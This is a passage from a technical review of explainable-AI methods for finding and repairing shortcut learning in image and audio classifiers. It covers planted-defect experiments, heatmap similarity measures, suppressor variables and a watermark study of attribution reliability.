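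OSCAR needs roughly aligned images, so that a region shows the same part of the face or body in every image. It also needs enough data to train a balanced baseline, and labels for the suspected attribute. Because it needs these labels, it works only in the known-signal setting, and anyone who has them can compare the audited network's accuracy across groups directly. For ResNet50 on portraits, accuracy in the worst group was only about 21%, which reveals the fault without OSCAR. OSCAR also estimates where the shortcut is, but the same region can rank highly for two networks that use different features inside it.

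### Several shortcut groups in one dataset

OSCAR's median can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues addressed this in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026) by applying the comparison to each image separately. For each image, they make two maps of how much each region contributes to a partial correlation. The shortcut map uses the correlation between the audited and attribute networks, controlling for the baseline network. The task map uses the correlation between the audited and baseline networks, controlling for the attribute network.

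The software joins the two maps and searches for recurring patterns. K-means assigns each image to one group, while non-negative matrix factorisation describes each image as a mixture of groups, which suits images with more than one shortcut. The main experiments use eight groups.

The researchers tested five datasets: portraits, chest X-rays, birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, breast cancer tissue and skin lesions. They again created strong spurious correlations in the training data. Of the ten most typical images in one group of portraits, nine showed men, eight showed people with blond hair, and the network misclassified nine. Such examples are easy to interpret, but the researchers displayed only the two of the eight groups with the highest error rates.

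Groups learned from half of the test images also helped locate errors in the other half. The 20% of images with the highest predicted risk contained well over 20% of the errors. This could help an auditor choose which images to inspect, although estimating the risk requires correct labels for the first half.

The tests of whether networks rely on the shortcuts were less convincing. The researchers covered one eighth of each image, choosing regions from the shortcut map, from the task map or at random. If a network relies on the shortcut regions, covering them should reduce the accuracy gap between its best and worst groups. For ResNet50 on chest X-rays, covering regions from the group shortcut maps narrowed the gap by 5.9 points, but covering random regions narrowed it by 5.7. On breast tissue, covering regions from the group shortcut maps widened the gap by 9.7 points. A shortcut such as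 tissue colour may cover the whole image, so hiding one eighth leaves most of it visible.

Covering the task regions usually lowered accuracy much more. On bird images, ResNet50's accuracy fell by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 for random regions. The method therefore seems better at finding the evidence for the correct label than at finding the shortcut.

It can also produce false alarms. A region contributes positively when both networks rank it higher than expected, but also when both rank it lower, so a bright area on a shortcut map may be one that neither network uses much. Like OSCAR, the method tests one known attribute at a time.

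### From detection to repair

Once researchers have located a shortcut, they can try to weaken it without retraining the model. Neuhaus and colleagues subtract the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class score. They use AUC to measure how well a model's confidence separates real examples of a class from photographs that show only the spurious feature. For the network in which they found the features, the average AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. The repair had a much smaller effect when transferred to stronger networks. For a large ConvNeXt, for example, the average AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.913.

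The OSCAR study instead rescaled internal features according to their location. For ResNet50 on portraits, this raised accuracy in the worst group from about 21% to 75%. On X-rays, it rose only from 26% to 30%, and for InceptionV3 it fell slightly. The researchers tuned the scaling on balanced data with known groups, which the original network didn't have, so the comparison favours the rescaled network. But rescaling with maps whose regions had been moved produced little average improvement for ResNet50 on portraits, so the locations did matter.

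The shortcut-group study repeated a similar adjustment five times on vision transformers. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank on all five datasets but remained larger than in the balanced baselines:

| Data | Gap before repair | Gap after five rounds | Gap in balanced baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 23.7 points | 13.9 | 7 |
| Chest X-rays | 36.9 points | 16.6 | 10 |
| Birds | 41.6 points | 23.9 | 6 |
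| Breast tissue | 31.6 points | 25.0 | 11 |
| Skin lesions | 38.2 points | 31.7 | 14 |

The method requires the balanced baseline network, so using that network directly would be a simpler and more effective repair, unless it is worse in some other way.

Other repairs continue training the model but require labels showing which images contain the spurious feature. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy can supply those labels when data are scarce. They used nine versions of five image datasets. Eight versions each had only 800 training images, with eight in each underrepresented group. The ninth contained 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size correlated naturally with their stage of development.

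SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine versions. It failed on both versions of the portraits in which gender predicted hair colour, and on one version each of two other datasets. Some of the successes required extensive tuning of the network layer, the number of eigenvalues and the clustering method. The researchers knew what the spurious feature was, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have reproduced the results.

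They then compared several repairs. One, RR-ClArC, estimates the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious feature, then continues training with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction. Another, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs neither SpRAy nor group labels. It uses a generative model to alter an image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. For example, if the watermark has become darker but the face still isn't smiling, the method adds the altered image to the training data with the label "not smiling".

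The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and spurious feature. In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature predicts both classes. In the asymmetric versions, it is rare in one class and appears in half of the other.

| Data | No repair | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
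| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 51.3 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Breast tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

With SpRAy labels, RR-ClArC made the follicle classifier worse than before the repair. On symmetric squares, RR-ClArC did better with SpRAy's imperfect labels than with the true ones. This is probably because model selection was unreliable, since the validation data contained only two images from each underrepresented group.

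Generated counterexamples gave the best average group accuracy on six of the nine versions when the other methods had true labels. The teacher, a network trained on balanced data, stood in for a human expert and gave the method information that the other repairs lacked. Bender had also helped to develop the method. On follicles, the only dataset with a natural spurious correlation, retraining just the last layer on a balanced set of 372 images was much simpler and came close, at 82.7% compared with 83.9% for counterexamples. With SpRAy labels, this retraining reached only 76.1%.

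Developers can also train a model to put less attribution on regions that an expert has marked as irrelevant. Anders and colleagues warn that this may not correct the model, because earlier work had shown that training can change heatmaps almost arbitrarily without changing the predictions. A heatmap that moves from the watermark to the mouth is therefore weaker evidence that the repair worked than a test of whether the model still relies on the watermark.

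## Experiments that plant a known defect in an image classifier

Searching a real dataset for shortcuts doesn't reveal how many were missed, so some researchers plant a defect themselves. They alter the training data or the network, then check that the network relies on the defect before computing heatmaps. They compare these heatmaps with a reference, such as an ideal heatmap or the heatmap of a sound network.

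*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from experiments with planted defects might not transfer to real cases, and proposes a shared collection of carefully designed datasets and faulty models.

### Four kinds of bug

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of bug and tested 15 attribution methods. Two kinds were in the training data, one was in the network's weights, and one was a mismatch between the network and the images it received.

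| Planted bug | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|
| Spurious background | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels on 10% of training images | An image's heatmap looked similar whether its label was right or wrong |
| Weights reset to random values | Six methods hardly responded to changes in the upper layers |
| Unfamiliar test images | Heatmaps often looked normal, although the order of the pixel scores had changed |

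For the first bug, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals. The background alone was therefore enough for a prediction. This test doesn't show that the network ignored the animals, which the researchers could have tested with pictures of birds in a bamboo forest.

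The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that puts all the attribution on the background. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures window by window:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. The small constants c and d prevent division by zero. The final value is the average over all windows, which is 1 for identical pictures and usually close to 0 for unrelated ones.

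Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08. Both compute gradients for many noisy copies of the image, then either square the average or take the variance. This probably leaves a few bright points on a dark picture, unlike an evenly bright background.

A second reference weights the ideal heatmap by each method's own attribution for the background alone. Against this reference, all 15 methods scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad rose from 0.075 to 0.98, the highest score. But this scoring partly compares a method with itself, so a method could score well by highlighting the same few points in the background every time. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can diagnose a spurious background. That conclusion is fair for most of the methods, though the researchers knew about the background in advance.

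For the second bug, they compared heatmaps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the correct label for that image and one with a wrong label. The heatmaps were similar for every method, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. This similarity isn't surprising, since a network can use the same outline of a dog to answer "dog" or "bird". The network trained with wrong labels may also have failed to learn many of them. Its training accuracy was 93.2%, and if that was measured against the labels it was trained on, its errors could include up to two-thirds of the mislabeled images.

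The third bug imitates a coding error that resets part of a trained network to random weights. The researchers reset the layers of an ImageNet network one after another, starting with the layer closest to the output. The heatmaps of six methods, including Guided Backprop, DeconvNet and one variant of LRP, hardly changed at first, so someone using one of these methods could see a normal heatmap even though the network was broken.

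These methods work backwards through the network and favour positive contributions. Doing this layer after layer tends to erase the differences between starting points. Suppose each layer turns two scores (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). After three layers, (1, 0) becomes (14, 13) and (0, 1) becomes (13, 14), which are almost the same even though the starting points don't overlap. If each layer instead produces (2a − b, 2b − a), the results are (14, −13) and (−13, 14), which are easy to tell apart.

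Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compared the insensitive methods to edge detectors, which need neither a model nor training data. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task can confound the comparison. For example, if all the useful information is in one object, heatmaps from different networks may look alike because of the pictures rather than a flaw in the method. This bug also matters little in practice, because a network with a random top layer gives obviously wrong answers. Participants in the 2020 user study rejected the network for that reason.

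For the fourth bug, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, and compared the heatmaps with those of a network trained on clothing. Gradient heatmaps from the clothing and digit networks had an SSIM of 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was only 0.001. Both heatmaps probably followed the shape of the garment, but the order of the pixels within it was unrelated. A person comparing them by eye probably couldn't see that difference, although software could detect it.

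### Tags, stripes and blur

The background experiment had no defect-free network for comparison, so it could not measure false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues included one in their 2022 experiments. Their networks classified hand X-rays by five stages of bone development, knee X-rays by five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs by ten breeds. In each experiment, they planted one of three signals in a single class: the hospital tag "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to the pre-puberty class of hand X-rays.

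The spurious score, which they used to verify reliance, can be written for a signal c that goes with class j as

SC(c, j) = P(f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

where f(x) is the class that the network predicts for image x, and x + c is the same image with the signal added. Suppose a network assigns 150 untagged hand X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 135 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 135/150 = 0.9. This is above the threshold of 0.85, so the network counts as faulty.

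Networks that score between 0.1, the limit for a normal network, and 0.85 belong to neither group. The results therefore describe networks that nearly always follow the signal. A network that uses the tag only when the bones are hard to read might produce less obvious heatmaps.

Let E_F and E_N be the heatmaps of the faulty and normal networks, G an ideal heatmap with all its attribution on the signal, and S the SSIM. The measures are:

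- Known Spurious Signal Detection Measure: K-SSD = S(E_F(x + c), G)
- Cause-for-Concern Measure: CCM = S(E_F(x), E_N(x))
- False Alarm Measure: FAM = S(E_N(x + c), E_F(x + c))
- a variant of the False Alarm Measure: FAM-GT = S(E_N(x + c), G)

A good method has a high K-SSD and low values on the other three. For the tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
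|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues roughly classify similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The faulty network's heatmaps, with K-SSD values of 0.65 to 0.81, therefore have moderate to high similarity to the ideal heatmap. The researchers conclude that the methods can detect a visible signal that the inspector already knows about. Results for the stripes were similar.

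The K-SSD values are less impressive when compared with FAM-GT. With the plain gradient, the faulty network's heatmaps have a similarity of 0.65 to the ideal, but the normal network's heatmaps reach 0.56 even though that network does not rely on the tag. For dog breeds, the normal network scores higher than the faulty one, at 0.76 against 0.71. An inspector who took a highlighted tag as proof that the network relies on it would therefore raise many false alarms. A 2026 study of watermarks examines this problem directly.

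Guided Backprop has the highest K-SSD, but also the highest CCM and FAM. The random-weights bug suggests that this may be because the method responds weakly to the network's upper layers. If so, its heatmaps will look alike for faulty and normal networks, and may highlight the sharp edges of a tag in both.

The CCM values are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that heatmaps of untagged images do not reveal the fault. Guided Backprop's value of 0.75 fits this conclusion, but the other methods' values of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak similarity by the researchers' own guide, so those methods' heatmaps differed quite a lot between the two networks. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation, since two normal networks that start from different random weights could also produce different heatmaps. Interpreting the CCM values requires that comparison as a baseline.

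The background blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. On hand X-rays, the K-SSD fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, and the highest value on any task was 0.35. These figures are in some doubt because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. Even if the background were highlighted, an inspector could not tell from this whether the network was responding to the blur or to something else there.

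Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied them as concepts, but the scores for clinical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal the fault. An automatic version cuts images into segments and treats these as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and the segmentation was ineffective for the stripes and blur.

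Software now automates part of the reliance test for visible features. In *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026), the user names a feature in words, and a vision-language model helps find 50 images that show it and locate the patches that contain it. The software then hides those patches and measures the change in the audited model's output. Its ranking of features correlated with a ranking from more precise masks at 0.42 to 0.62 on photographs of faces and 0.26 to 0.34 on everyday scenes. At this level of agreement, a low rank isn't good evidence that a model ignores the feature.

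### Images without the planted signal

An experiment with sheep and cows shows why the choice of test image matters. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a red square to the bottom right corner of training images of sheep and left the test images unchanged. The network learned to use the square, and it often classified sheep without one as cows.

For one of these errors, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The heatmap may accurately show where the visible evidence was, but it doesn't explain the error because it could not highlight a missing feature, as with the untagged horse in the invented example. A viewer might conclude that the network had based its prediction on the right animal and simply confused two similar species.

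The researchers therefore traced the error back to the training images. For a test image and a training image, they calculated

S = cos(∇L_test, ∇L_train)

where each ∇L is the gradient of the network's loss with respect to its weights. A high S means that an update which improves the prediction on the training image would also improve it on the test image. A negative S means that it would make the test prediction worse. The gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels then gives a heatmap of that training image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

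Bacha and George repeated the idea on small images of dogs, ships and cars. They added a patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs, and then to test images of ships. As more of the training dogs had the patch, the network mistook more of the patched ships for dogs. In the heatmaps of the most harmful training images, a larger share of the brightest pixels also fell inside the patch. Accuracy on dogs without the patch did not drop much until nearly all of the training dogs had it, so testing on ordinary dog photographs would have given little warning of the shortcut.

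This second experiment started from test images with the patch, so it belongs to the known-signal setting. The sheep result is closer to discovery, because the inspector starts from an unexplained error and no patch is visible. But the method requires access to the training data, where a red square on the sheep would be obvious to anyone who browsed the images. The method would be more useful for a subtler signal, or for a dataset too large to browse. The inspector also needs an error to start from, but test images from the same source as the training data would usually contain the square too, so the network would classify them correctly.

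### Chest X-rays and speech

Attribution methods do better in some planted-signal experiments. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, added three types of artificial confounder to a chest X-ray task. They tested five methods for explaining a trained network, along with Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. SHAP and Attri-Net performed best, and the researchers conclude that both can reliably identify the faulty behaviour.

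That conclusion is more favourable than the one from the 2022 study of hand and knee X-rays, but the two don't necessarily conflict. The 2022 study did not include SHAP, and it also found that attribution could locate a visible signal on images that contained it. Its less favourable results concerned false alarms and unknown signals. However, the ranking of methods differs between experiments. In the 2020 experiment with birds and dogs, a version of SHAP scored lowest of all 15 methods against the second reference. Differences in the SHAP versions, the signals and the scoring may all have contributed, so a method's success with one planted defect is weak evidence that it will detect another.

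Planted signals can also test attribution methods on audio. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) used recordings of happy, angry, sad and neutral speech. They added one of 40 coughs at a random point in each happy recording. The AUC for recognising happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which is good evidence that the model had learned to use the coughs. Running the same model on the test recordings without the coughs would have tested this more directly.

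To explain a prediction, the researchers divided the recording into 100-millisecond segments. They made 3,000 copies of the recording, silenced a random group of segments in each, and recorded the model's output. They then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the output from the pattern of silences. The segments that contributed most to the random forest's predictions received the highest scores. These scores separated cough segments from the rest with an average AUC of 0.92.

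In one example, the model trained with coughs gave the cough the highest score. A model trained on the original recordings gave most weight to the word "great", but it also gave some to the cough. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that the cough did affect this model's output slightly, because the training data probably contained very few coughs. If so, the attribution was accurate, but an auditor could still mistake it for evidence of a learned shortcut.

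The researchers argue that the explanations would expose the problem to someone who didn't know about it. This is plausible for coughs, which are easy to recognise and have nothing to do with happiness. But the researchers measured only how well the scores located coughs whose positions they knew. They did not test whether an uninformed listener would reach the right conclusion. A highlighted breath or change in background hum would be easier to overlook than a cough.

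The same study shows how much the result can depend on the scoring rule. A common alternative to checking attributions against known locations is to silence the highest-scoring segments and measure how far the model's output falls. In a task of counting kick drums, SHAP ranked first among the methods when scored by the fall in output, but last when scored against the drums' true positions.

### Whether heatmaps contain evidence that people can't see

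*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* partly responds to the 2022 study's conclusion about unknown signals, arguing that a heatmap may contain evidence of a fault even if people can't see it. To test this, the researchers replaced the human inspector with a second network that takes one heatmap and classifies it as coming from a faulty or a sound model.

They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a vertical stripe or noise across the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models from different random starting weights. They trained the judge on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30. The judge therefore had to find a difference that was consistent across models, which addresses the main weakness of the CCM.

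In theory, the lowest loss that a judge can achieve is

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of heatmaps, in bits. D is 0 if faulty and sound models produce the same distribution of heatmaps, and 1 if their heatmaps never overlap. Real judges often fell short of this ideal, so the researchers used accuracy as the score instead. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

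The table gives the judge's accuracy for Integrated Gradients. The last column covers images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it.

| Dataset | Planted signal | All images | Other classes, no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 79.9% | 59.0% |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% |
| dSprites | Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 100% |
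| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The 3dshapes heatmaps in the last column have no obvious sign of a fault, but the results show that an image without the signal can still produce a heatmap with information about it. The amount of information depends heavily on the dataset, and the figures for dSprites are much lower.

The researchers also found a problem with the earlier measures. They created artificial heatmaps ranging from ideal to pure noise. The judge's accuracy fell from 82.3% for ideal heatmaps to 51.2% for noise, as it should. But the K-SSD fell only from 1.000 to 0.965, and the CCM was above 0.99 for both. Adebayo and colleagues had reported an SSIM below 0.0003 for two pictures of random noise.

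The scale of the heatmaps could explain this contradiction. For two unrelated noise pictures with the same average brightness and variance σ², SSIM is about d / (2σ² + d), where d is a constant, commonly 0.0009 for pictures with values between 0 and 1. With this d, SSIM is about 0.005 when σ = 0.3 but 0.998 when σ = 0.001, because d is then much larger than σ². The same kind of noise can therefore look unrelated or almost identical, depending on how the software scales it. Values such as 0.65 or 0.81 are comparable only between heatmaps with the same scaling, and the guide to weak, moderate and high similarity may not apply to another study.

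It is less clear whether an engineer could use the hidden evidence. The judge learned from 140 models that were correctly labeled for the same signal it later had to detect. The signal was unknown only in that many of the test images did not contain it. Training the judge on one signal, such as squares, and testing it on another, such as stripes, would be closer to the engineer's problem.

The judge may also have detected heatmap differences unrelated to reliance on the shortcut, because the faulty models were trained on altered images and the sound ones on clean images. A useful control would be a third group of models trained on images where the square appeared equally often in every class, so the square would not help predict the class. If the judge called these models faulty, it would be detecting the altered training data.

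People would probably do worse than the judge, since the researchers describe the evidence as often imperceptible. An engineer with a single network also has no labelled collection of faulty and sound models to learn from. She could train such a collection, but she would first have to decide which signal to plant, so she would again be working in the known-signal setting.

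## False alarms from features that carry no class information

In the experiments with planted tags, heatmaps of normal networks often highlighted the tag too, although those networks did not rely on it. Some of these false alarms may arise because attribution methods tend to highlight anything bright or sharp-edged. In other cases, the model does use the highlighted feature, but for a legitimate purpose.

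### A model that subtracts noise

Suppose a label is either +1 or −1 and a model receives two measurements. The first is the label plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone:

x₁ = label + noise, x₂ = noise

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use this example, in which the best model is x₁ − x₂ (XAI is short for explainable AI). If the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, there are four equally likely cases:

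| Label | x₁ | x₂ | Output x₁ − x₂ | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

A classifier that uses only x₂ can do no better than chance, because x₂ is +1 half the time for either label. One that uses only x₁ can be right three times out of four, since a value of 0 does not determine the label. The difference between the two features always gives the correct label, so x₂ is a suppressor.

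The contributions are weight times value, with a baseline of zero, as in the earlier horse example. The usual version of SHAP gives the same numbers because both measurements average zero. In the second row, x₂ receives the whole score of 1 and x₁ receives nothing. An auditor who knew that x₂ was only noise would probably suspect a shortcut.

Looking only at the highest-ranked features doesn't solve the problem. Wilming and colleagues also analyse a more general case, in which x₁ and x₂ contain noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear model then has weights in the ratio

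|w₂| / |w₁| = |c| × s₁ / s₂

If the noise in x₁ is three times as large as the noise in x₂ and the correlation between them is 0.8, the suppressor x₂ gets 2.4 times the weight of x₁, the only feature that predicts the label by itself. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance (the drop in performance after shuffling a feature) all give the suppressor a nonzero score.

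In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model would use age to correct the blood pressure reading. They apply the same argument to protected attributes such as sex and race, which a model may use to remove their influence from other features. A high attribution score for sex is therefore not enough to show that a model discriminates.

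Glass-box models have the same problem. An additive model of the example above would show a falling line for x₂, and a reader could easily take it to mean that high values of x₂ make the label +1 less likely. The line correctly describes the model but not the relationship between x₂ and the label.

### Whether a suppressor is a false alarm

A reliance test can't determine whether a feature carries class information. Changing x₂ from −1 to +1 in the second row changes the output from 1 to −1, which shows only that the model relies on x₂. Haufe and colleagues make the same objection to evaluations that remove highly scored features and measure the loss of performance, because a method that highlights suppressors will do well in these evaluations.

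*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that people who see a high score assume the feature is related to the label. It therefore proposes that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the label. By that standard, the score for x₂ is a false alarm.

But x₂ is uninformative only on its own. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes unconditional association, in which a feature helps predict the label on its own, from conditional association, in which it helps once other features are known. When x₁ is 0, x₂ determines the label. The label and the noise are unrelated, but both affect x₁, so learning x₁ makes each informative about the other. Statisticians call a variable like x₁ a collider.

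Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend the opposite standard for most uses. They compare two versions of SHAP. The interventional version changes features independently and so describes the model, while the observational version accounts for correlations between features. In one test, they trained a model to predict death within five years without body mass index as an input. The interventional version gave body mass index a score of zero, but the observational version gave it a nonzero score because it correlated with features the model used. An auditor looking for bugs could mistake that score for evidence that the model used body mass index directly, although the score might also help reveal that other features were acting as proxies for an excluded one.

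Even the observational version doesn't reliably give a suppressor a score of 0. In the first row of the table, x₁ = 2 determines the label, and x₂ gets a score of 0. In the second row, neither measurement changes the expected output by itself, but together they raise it from 0 to 1, so the Shapley rule gives each ½.

For debugging, Chen and colleagues have the better argument, because a suppressor can cause the model to fail. Suppose the sensor for x₂ comes loose at another hospital and always reads 0. The model then outputs x₁, which is 0 in half of the cases, and its output no longer separates the labels. An engineer would want to know about this dependence, even though x₂ was never a shortcut. Deleting x₂ and retraining would be a mistake, because it would lower accuracy from 100% to 75%.

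A separate check on the training data can help distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut. The Pattern method, which Wilming and colleagues include in their comparison, computes each feature's covariance with the model's output. In this example, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, starts with a local linear approximation such as LIME's, then measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output among similar training examples. PatternLocal reduced false positives on a benchmark of shapes hidden in noise, but it needs representative training data and features that mean the same thing in every example. It also would not reveal the loose sensor, because it is designed to give x₂ a score of zero.

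Checking features one at a time can miss a real shortcut, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that such checks are insufficient. Suppose a marker on the left of an X-ray is associated with disease at one hospital and with health at another. In the combined data, the marker's position may be unrelated to disease. A network that can recognise the hospital could still use the marker to predict disease.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

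Members of the group that developed these arguments about suppressors tested image heatmaps in a study from February 2026. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 9,600 photographs and a translucent white watermark. There were three versions of the data:

- confounded, with the watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats
- balanced, with the watermark on 50% of each
- clean, with no watermarks

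The table gives the AUC of each kind of network on each kind of test data. These figures are for watermarks in random positions.

| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | Clean test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.918 | 0.793 | 0.869 |
| Balanced | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.888 |
| Clean | 0.836 | 0.850 | 0.897 |

The confounded networks did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the class, which is good evidence that they had learned a shortcut. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

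The researchers then computed heatmaps for identical test photographs with and without the watermark. They measured how strongly each heatmap highlighted the watermarked area:

relative importance = (average |score| in the watermarked area) / (average |score| in the whole image)

The watermark covers about 12% of the image, so a value of 2 means that it receives about 24% of the total attribution.

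The next table gives the averages for cats with a watermark in a fixed position. Deconvolution passes signals backwards through the network. LRP-ε is LRP with a constant added to the denominator, and LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions separately. The edge filter and the raw pixel values do not use a network.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
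| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Raw pixel values | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

All five methods gave the watermark its highest importance scores in the clean networks, which were trained without watermarks, so an inspector relying on these scores would suspect the wrong networks. The edge filter cannot reflect anything a network has learned, yet its value was close to that of Integrated Gradients for the confounded networks.

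Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the network's training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%, though this effect was statistically significant and in the expected direction. Results for watermarks in random positions were similar.

### The inverted-colour test

The watermark was brighter than most of the image and had sharp edges. To separate these effects, the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. This kept the information and edges in the pictures the same but gave the watermark low values. New networks trained on the reversed data were about as accurate as the original ones.

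Adding the watermark now lowered the relative importance of the area in all three settings for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε. For Integrated Gradients, the area's relative importance fell in the confounded and balanced settings but did not visibly change in the clean one. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present.

This is probably because Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and a baseline, which was zero here. Suppose a bright pixel has a value of 0.9 and an average gradient of 2, giving a score of 1.8. After the reversal, its value is 0.1 and the equivalent gradient is −2, giving a score of −0.2. The zero baseline represented black before the reversal and white afterwards, so the reversal brought a white watermark much closer to the baseline.

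An auditor could therefore hide or reveal the same watermark by changing an encoding that viewers never see. The two calculations compare the image with different baselines, so this doesn't mean that the method ignores the network.

### How far the watermark result goes

The researchers conclude that visual salience, such as brightness or contrast, drives attribution much more than what the network has learned does. They suggest re-examining earlier successes in which the informative feature was also salient. Their results firmly support the narrower claim that a highlighted watermark is very weak evidence that a network has learned to use it as a shortcut.

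The stronger claim, that attribution is largely independent of the model, has several problems. One is that relative importance uses absolute scores, which discard the sign. Suppose a confounded network gives +0.2 to each of ten watermark pixels because they all count as evidence for "dog". A balanced network might give +0.2 to five of them and −0.2 to the other five. The signed scores would add up to 2 for the first network and 0 for the second, but the absolute scores would add up to 2 for both. Signed scores might therefore have separated the networks better.

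Some of the importance that heatmaps give the watermark in the clean networks may also be accurate. With the watermark in a fixed position, these networks' AUC fell from 0.898 on clean images to 0.871 on the balanced test set, where only half the images had a watermark, so the unfamiliar watermark disturbed their predictions somewhat. A heatmap that highlights it may reflect real sensitivity, which is a possible bug but not a learned shortcut. The training data also mattered more in comparisons with the clean networks, where it explained between 3% and 33% of the variation.

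The 2% to 3% figure combines images with and without the watermark, which makes the effect of training look smaller. For cats with the watermark, the published averages and standard errors imply that whether the training data was confounded or balanced explains about 11% of the variation in scores for Integrated Gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ, but less than 1% for Deconvolution. Even these figures may overstate how well the methods work in practice, because the researchers averaged each image's score over five networks, while an auditor usually has only one.

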